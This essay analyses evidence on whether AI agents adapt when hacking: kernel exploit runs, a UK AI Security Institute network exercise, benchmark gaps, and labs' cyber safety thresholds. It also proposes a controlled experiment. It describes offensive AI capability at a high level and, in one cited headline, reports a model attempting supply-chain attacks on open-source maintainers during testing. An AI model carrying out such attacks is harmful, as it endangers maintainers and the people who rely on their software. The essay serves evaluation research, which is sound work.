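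In the kernel run, 221 of the 1,169 exploits used a flaw that another exploit had already covered. If the agents had been drawing at random from a pool of equally easy flaws, that many repeats would suggest a pool of about 2,700, of which they found a third. The agents surely weren't drawing at random, since a sensible pipeline sends scouts to different parts of the code, which would reduce repeats and make the pool look too large. Still, it seems unlikely that the run exhausted the kernel's flaws, and the agents would probably have found more with a larger budget.

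### A hardened network with no planted way in

An AI agent searching source code for vulnerabilities can check thousands of separate places, and a failure in one doesn't affect the others. The steps in breaking into a company's network depend more on each other, because the attacker has to get in somewhere and then use each compromised machine to reach the next. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built a series of simulated networks to test models on this kind of attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company.

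The AI Security Institute followed its earlier cyber exercises with harder ones, built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's authority on digital security. The abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the hardest, Zero Energy, as a company network whose design had gone through a security review and whose builders had not deliberately left a way in. Even the builders didn't know of one, which is unusual. In most exercises, someone has planted the flaws and knows the intended solution, so the agent can assume that a solution exists and that it looks like the ones in published puzzles.

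GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the 12th. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the institute tested for comparison, never succeeded. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the median cost was $168.

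The conditions helped the models in three ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. Nobody was defending the network, so the agents didn't have to avoid detection, and a failed attempt lost them only time. A mistake in the setup also gave them more access at the start than the institute had intended. Switching off the safeguards doesn't affect the question of adaptation, but the other two conditions do. With defenders present, each failed attempt could have made the next one harder. The extra access may have spared the agents the hardest step, although GPT-5.6 Sol still failed.

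#### Every run succeeded

Twelve successes in 12 runs is a much stronger result than 12 successes scattered over 1,200. By the same method as for the 2024 results, the lower end of the 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is the solution of

p^12 = 0.025

or 74%. The institute therefore didn't need many runs to get a lucky one, and breadth across runs can't explain the result.

Breadth within a run is harder to exclude. Suppose that an agent tries 100 ideas per run, that each has a 3% chance of working, and that it learns nothing from its failures. It still succeeds in

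1 − (1 − 0.03)^100 = 95%

of runs. If the network takes five such steps in a row, though, guessing whole sequences at random is hopeless, with a chance of 0.03⁵, or about 1 in 41 million per guess. An agent that notices when one step has worked, and builds on it, needs only about 33 tries per step, or 167 in all. So the more steps an attack needs, the more certain it is that the agent used what it learned along the way. In reporting the result, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) speaks of attack paths that it hadn't intentionally placed, and both Astra models did original security research to find them.

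This is good evidence that the agents used successes to choose what to try next. It is weaker evidence that they used failures to drop a wrong guess, because the agent in my invented network gets in without ever doing that. Stronger evidence would be a run in which the agent took a wrong path, realized this from the network's responses, and changed its plan. This almost certainly happened many times in a five-hour run, but the success rate doesn't measure it.

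The jump from no successes to nothing but successes also looks more dramatic than it is, because all the runs attack a single network. On one target, a moderate improvement can carry a model from just short of a solution to reliably past it. The security company Irregular tested the same two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on a wider range of real software and hardware in which nobody had planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

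| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra improved a great deal, but by far less than a jump from zero to 100%. Oddly, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard than on medium. Either there are few tasks at each level, or the people who assigned the levels judged difficulty by something other than what makes a task hard for a model.

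Irregular also has a test of complete attacks that is meant to include adapting and recovering from failed steps. The average success rate on it rose from 27% to 59%. This is more direct evidence of whether agents can adapt, since an agent that can't recover should do badly on the test. But the score also depends on the other skills the attack requires, and an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less recovery.

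### Maintainers and sceptics

For years, open-source maintainers mainly complained that AI vulnerability reports were wrong. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a widely used data transfer program, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of worthless submissions, many of them written by AI. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the Linux kernel's main maintainers, described the early reports as "AI slop". In remarks quoted in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, he said the quality improved within about a month in early 2026 and that "now we have real reports".

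Since then, the complaint has been about volume. TechSpot (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman has shown a graph on which each kernel release from version 6.9 to 6.19 fixed about 500 vulnerabilities with CVE numbers. The figure has since risen to nearly 2,000. Kernel developers give a CVE number to almost any fix that might matter for security, so the figure isn't a count of serious flaws, but it does show how much work has arrived. Some of that work comes from outside OpenAI. TechSpot credits the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with helping to uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects, including the kernel.

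OpenAI's figure of $1,279 per flaw leaves out this human work. If a kernel developer needs two hours to check a flaw and its patch, checking 948 flaws would take about 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. Only 61 had fixes in the kernel by the end of the ten days. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a scheme the company started in June 2026 to help with this, in which security engineers, some from the firm Trail of Bits, review the AI findings before they reach the maintainers. This review improves the reports, but people still do part of the work of separating real and important flaws from the rest.

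Sceptics also ask how much credit the AI deserves for a discovery. In 2026 the security firm Theori made public Copy Fail, a serious Linux flaw. Theori described the find as AI-assisted, but said that it began with an insight from one of its researchers, Taeyang Lee, who was studying how the kernel's encryption code handles data from files held in memory. Lee suggested where to look, and the AI did much of the searching. People have since argued about whether anyone would have found the flaw without AI. For judging adaptation, it matters more that a person made the first guess, which is often the hardest part to get right. In the kernel run, by contrast, scouts made the first guesses, and people contributed mostly at the end.

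The response to the Zero Energy result has been less sceptical. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. For a company deciding how quickly to install updates, it makes little difference whether an agent got in by revising its guesses or by trying everything. None of these tests had defenders, but the distinction matters more when a target does, because trying everything is slow and easy to notice.

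## The inference from success rates to adaptive capability

The 2024 scores look like evidence that AI agents can't adapt, and the discoveries of 2026 look like evidence that they can. Neither conclusion follows from the scores alone. The pessimistic argument needs four premises:

1. An agent does much worse when it has no description of the flaw.
2. The two conditions differ only in that the agent without a description has to adapt.
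3. The agent fails because of its model, not its scaffold or its budget.
4. A model that adapts badly in security adapts badly elsewhere.

The optimistic argument also needs four:

1. Nobody had reported the flaws that the agent exploited.
2. The agent succeeded by revising its guesses, not by trying a huge number of things.
3. People didn't supply the strategy.
4. A model that adapts well in security adapts well elsewhere.

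Small doubts about each premise add up. Someone who thinks each of four premises is 80% likely to be true, and treats them as independent, should think there is only about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that all four are true.

### From a large gap to weak adaptation

The 2024 gap rests on just 15 flaws, which invites the objection that it was luck. But the same flaws appear in both conditions, so we can compare them one by one. The agent exploited 13 with the description and 1 without. If that one is among the 13, the description made the difference on 12 flaws and hurt on none. If descriptions had no effect, each of those 12 would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 12 going the same way would be

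2 × (1/2)¹² = 0.05%

Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation. A bigger problem for the premise is that the best systems on CVE-Bench now show almost no gap. A defender of the pessimistic argument could reply that a gap might reappear on flaws that can't have been in the newer models' training data. Testing that would require a new measurement, since the old 7% result can't show whether it is true.

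The premise that the two conditions differ only in the need to adapt is much weaker, because a description also shrinks the search. On the invented website, a description raised the single-run success rate of an agent that never learns from 1.7% to 100%. An agent that adapts well should search more efficiently and so need less help, but even the ideal agent on that website succeeded in only 18% of runs without a description.

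It would therefore be fairer to compare an agent with those two extremes than with its own score when it has the description. If s is the agent's success rate without a description, r is the rate for random search and i is the rate for an ideal agent, then

adaptation score = (s − r) / (i − r)

An agent that succeeds on the website in 10% of runs scores (10 − 1.7) / (17.8 − 1.7) = 0.52, which is about halfway from random guessing to the best possible success rate, even though its description gap is up to 90 points. On a real program nobody knows the best possible rate, i, but researchers can estimate the random-guessing rate, r, by running an agent that searches at random.

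Blaming the model for the failures is also risky. On CVE-Bench, changing only the scaffold around GLM-5.2 cut its gap from 35 points to 2.5. Anthropic's safety policy page (2026) records the company's admission in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models as a result. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that other people may work much harder than the evaluators did to get the most out of a model.

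Token budgets have a similar effect. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a cyber "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete reliably. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's February 2026 estimate that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, at 80% reliability and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. On a simulated network, The Last Ones, the institute let some models use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many. A model that looks weak under the smaller limit may have failed only because it ran out of tokens.

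We could reply that a model isn't adapting by itself if it revises its guesses only when a program forces it to. I think that is fair, but it narrows the conclusion to "this model adapts badly in this loop with this budget". Also, one success in any scaffold shows that the system can do the task, while a failure in one scaffold doesn't rule out success in another.

### From unknown flaws to strong adaptation

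Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library, became public in December 2021. Anthropic has used it as an example in a draft scheme for rating jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. As IT Brief New Zealand describes the example, a model that identified the flaw before disclosure would have helped attackers greatly, but one that identifies it today gives them no extra help, because scanners and existing models can already identify it.

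Giving more weight to unknown vulnerabilities makes sense for rating danger, but not for rating adaptation. A model that had never read about Log4Shell would need the same reasoning to find it today as before its disclosure in 2021. Whether an agent adapts depends on what it does during the run, not on whether other people already knew about the flaw.

Testing agents on unreported flaws still rules out copying and remembering, which matters more as training data becomes more recent. Claude Mythos 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so its training data may cover many of the flaws in the benchmarks Anthropic uses to test it.

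The weakest premise of the optimistic argument is that the agent revised its guesses. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) compiles the public evidence on Mythos Preview for the research group Epoch AI. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki (2026), Ho found a large, real jump in building exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but a much less clear gain in finding flaws. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to the model, produced a burst of new CVE entries, but spending on the search surged at the same time.

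OpenAI's kernel runs partly address this objection, because the newer model did better even at equal cost. But that gain could have come from recognising more flaws at first sight.

A small calculation shows why more successes don't settle it. Suppose that we think an agent is equally likely to be a reviser, which learns from failures, or a coverer, which just tries everything. On ordinary flaws the reviser succeeds 80% of the time and the coverer 60%. After one success, the chance that we are watching a reviser is

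0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 57%

Ten successes in a row would push this to about 95%. But a coverer with a larger budget might also reach 80%, and then no number of successes could tell the two apart. Now take a flaw for which the obvious first guess is wrong, and say that the reviser succeeds 50% of the time and the coverer 5%. A single success gives

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 91%

So the choice of flaws matters more than the number of successes. Repeated successes with the same flaws are even weaker evidence that an agent can adapt. In Anthropic's Firefox test, for example, Mythos Preview nearly always used the same two bugs.

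The complete-attack test from Irregular comes closer to measuring whether models revise their approach. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on it, although it solved 20 of 22 separate, well-defined challenges at least once. The first figure is an average and the second a best result, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that models are better at individual steps than at recovering when a step goes wrong.

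People also supply more of the strategy than the headlines suggest. They pick the program, divide up the work and, in the case of Copy Fail, provide the first idea. They also usually provide a test of success, such as a crash or a hidden flag. Noticing that a guess was wrong is a large part of revising it, and a validator that reports "no crash" does that part for the agent. The best counterexample is Zero Energy, whose builders didn't know of a route they could have passed on.

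### Whether the skill carries over

Both arguments end with a claim about other fields, and the evidence for it is mixed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the AI Security Institute sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. If so, a security result is some evidence about the model's general abilities. But better programming alone could produce much of the improvement in hacking, since an agent that writes working code the first time has fewer failures to learn from.

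One reason for doubt is that software gives unusually clear feedback, such as a crash or a successful login, whereas in open-ended research the agent has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some very hard software tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved. On a more open-ended research task, though, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. This is only one model on one task, but it is the kind of failure we would expect if the model's skill depended on clear feedback.

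ARC-AGI-3 is a better outside check than another hacking test because CVE entries and hacking tutorials don't help with it. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 as a set of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out what the actions do, guess the goal and reach it. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people need, so trying everything lowers the score.

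When the test came out, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%. One of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, was already finding flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. So an agent could find flaws in a heavily tested browser without the ability these games measure, or at least without being able to show it in the games' format. This is quite strong evidence that discovering an unknown flaw does not by itself prove general adaptability.

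The scores have since changed a lot. In posts from November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a result ARC Prize verified. Changing the scaffold raised the same model's score by about 30 points, so separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's is as hard here as in security.

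I think these results support the optimistic conclusion about the newest models because they come from outside security, but the support is limited. Unlike the Linux kernel, the games are small and offer few possible actions, and people can solve all of them. Companies can also train models on similar games, which would make the format more familiar than it was in March. And a model that does well on both ARC-AGI-3 and Zero Energy may have two separate skills that happened to improve in the same year.

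### A matched experiment

The two weakest premises are that tasks with and without a vulnerability description differ only in the need to adapt, and that agents succeed by revising their guesses. One experiment could test both, and parts of it already exist. AgentCyberRange adds hints separately, and Srinivasan and colleagues compared chosen restarts with random ones.

It would need about 80 flaws that no model could have read about, either unreported or written for the test and kept private. For half of them, the standard check for that class should point to the wrong place. About 20 sound programs should be mixed in to see whether agents can stop looking. The agents would have no web access, and each would work under five levels of information:

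- only that a flaw may exist
- the class
- the location
- the class and the location
- the full description

Every run would have the same limits on tokens and on requests to the target. Both limits matter because a scanner can send thousands of requests using very few tokens. AISI notes that its simulated networks have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. A small penalty for each suspicious request would put blind trial and error at a disadvantage, as it is against a defended company.

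The controls do most of the work. Before each run, the model writes down a ranked list of guesses about the flaw, and three versions of the agent then use it:

| Version | How it chooses its next guess | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Decides freely after seeing the results | Nothing |
| Fixed order | Goes down its original list | Feedback from the target |
| Random switching | Draws from the list at random | Feedback and its own ranking |

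The two control versions would change their guess at the same points as the normal agent did on the same flaw, one choosing its next guess at random and the other following a fixed order. The fixed-order version is needed because a model that knows which flaws are common will beat random choice without learning anything during the run. If the normal agent beats the fixed-order version, it is using the target's responses.

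Two people who don't know the hint level or the outcome would then score a sample of the traces. For each result, they would note whether it counted against the agent's current guess and whether the agent's next action made sense given that. Sticking with a guess after weak evidence would count as correct. They should also record how far each attempt got. The AI Security Institute does this for The Last Ones, where Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts but averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

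The possible results would mean quite different things:

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Normal beats both controls, with a small description gap | The agent revises well |
| Normal beats both controls, with a large description gap | The agent revises, but the search is too big for its budget |
| Normal equals fixed order, and both beat random | The agent has good first guesses and doesn't learn from failures |
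| All three do equally well | Breadth is enough on these targets |
| All three fail even with the full description | The agent can't build the exploit, so its ability to revise remains untested |

The experiment is affordable. With 80 flaws, five levels, three versions and five attempts each, it takes 6,000 runs, which would cost $300,000 at $50 a run, or about a quarter of what OpenAI spent on the kernel. It could also detect a moderate effect. If the normal agent exploits 15 flaws that the fixed-order agent misses, and the fixed-order agent exploits 5 that the normal agent misses, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

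A reasonable objection to the controls is that a model made to pursue a guess it rates as implausible may do so badly, which would make the normal agent look better than it is. Researchers could check for this by comparing how well each version tests the correct guess after reaching it.

### How safety frameworks use the distinction

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. OpenAI's framework gives unknown flaws the clearest role. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level. The model can find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a novel strategy for a complete attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

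The zero-day route concerns new targets, and the other route concerns new methods. Neither requires the model to revise a guess, so a system that succeeded by trying everything would qualify. That is reasonable for a safety rule, because the victim is harmed just as much either way.

Unknown flaws less clearly separate "Critical" from "High", the level below. According to an earlier OpenAI post, "High" already covers models that can build working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or that help substantially with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants. "Critical" adds scale and independence from people. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached "Critical"; it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High". SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* reported that no earlier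 OpenAI model had reached "Critical".

Other assessors draw the line elsewhere:

| Assessor | Cyber threshold or measure | Role of unknown flaws |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Zero-day exploits in many hardened systems, or novel complete attacks, without human help | Central to one of the two routes |
| Google, "Cyber uplift level 1" | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
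| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) | None of its four thresholds is for cyber | None |
| AI Security Institute | Success on simulated networks, and time horizons | Some networks have no planted flaws |

The Google framework, which covers Google DeepMind's models, measures harm against a world without generative AI. A model that only helped criminals attack more companies through old, public flaws could cross the threshold. Evaluators therefore don't have to decide which flaws count as unknown, but they must estimate how much harm attackers would do with and without the model, which is harder to measure than a success rate.

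Anthropic's policy does separate known from novel threats, but for chemical and biological weapons. It has one threshold for helping people with basic training make existing kinds of weapon, and a higher one for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Cyber attacks fall under a separate compliance framework that sorts abilities into tiers. Anthropic published this framework to meet California's transparency law, and it reports its cyber tests apart from the evaluations under the main policy. Its safeguards use a different distinction, since Claude Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for flaws but blocks other risky security work.

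The AI Security Institute doesn't decide whether a company may release a model, so it publishes measurements and leaves others to set the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that cyber thresholds are hard to set and evaluate. Where thresholds are unclear, people rely on judgment. Reviewing a new Claude model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic's assessments "continue to ultimately be a function of vibes" and asked what result would have triggered the higher biology threshold. We could similarly ask how many hardened systems count as "many" in OpenAI's definition.

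### What a test on known flaws can rule out

For most organisations, unknown flaws are not the main problem. The security firm TrustedSec argues that stolen passwords, phishing, known vulnerabilities and weak internal barriers still do more damage, though it gives no figures. Dates collected by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy offer rough support for this, since evidence of a patch usually came before evidence of exploitation.

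Real attackers can read descriptions of known flaws too, so a high score with descriptions is a danger sign by itself, and a low score without them is no reassurance. In 2024, a safety assessor who looked only at GPT-4's 7% success rate without descriptions would have missed its 87% success rate with them.

A low score with full descriptions of the vulnerabilities is more reassuring. If an agent can't exploit flaws when it knows exactly what they are, it should do no better on similar flaws that it has to find. The exception is an agent that stumbles on an easier flaw, as AutoGPT did on CVE-Bench. The test also has to use a good scaffold and a generous budget, because otherwise the low score may be due to the test setup rather than the agent's ability.

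Even then, a small test can't rule out much. Suppose that an agent exploits none of 40 known flaws. Success rates up to the p that solves

(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05

are still consistent with this result, which gives p = 7%. An attacker who used such an agent on 100 companies, each with a different unpatched flaw, could have a 99.9% chance of getting into at least one. For an attacker with that many targets, breadth does the work and adaptation hardly matters.

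Tests also become less useful when models get too good at them. Anthropic turned to two new benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, because no existing public exploit test was hard enough for Mythos Preview. Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A perfect score doesn't show the limit of what a model can do, so assessors have to go back to open-ended searches for unreported flaws, which are harder to score and compare.

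Known and unknown flaws also call for different defences. A company can protect itself against an agent that exploits only public flaws by installing updates quickly, although tools that turn patches into exploits leave less time to do so. Unknown flaws have no update to install, so the company can only limit how far an intruder gets and try to notice the intrusion.
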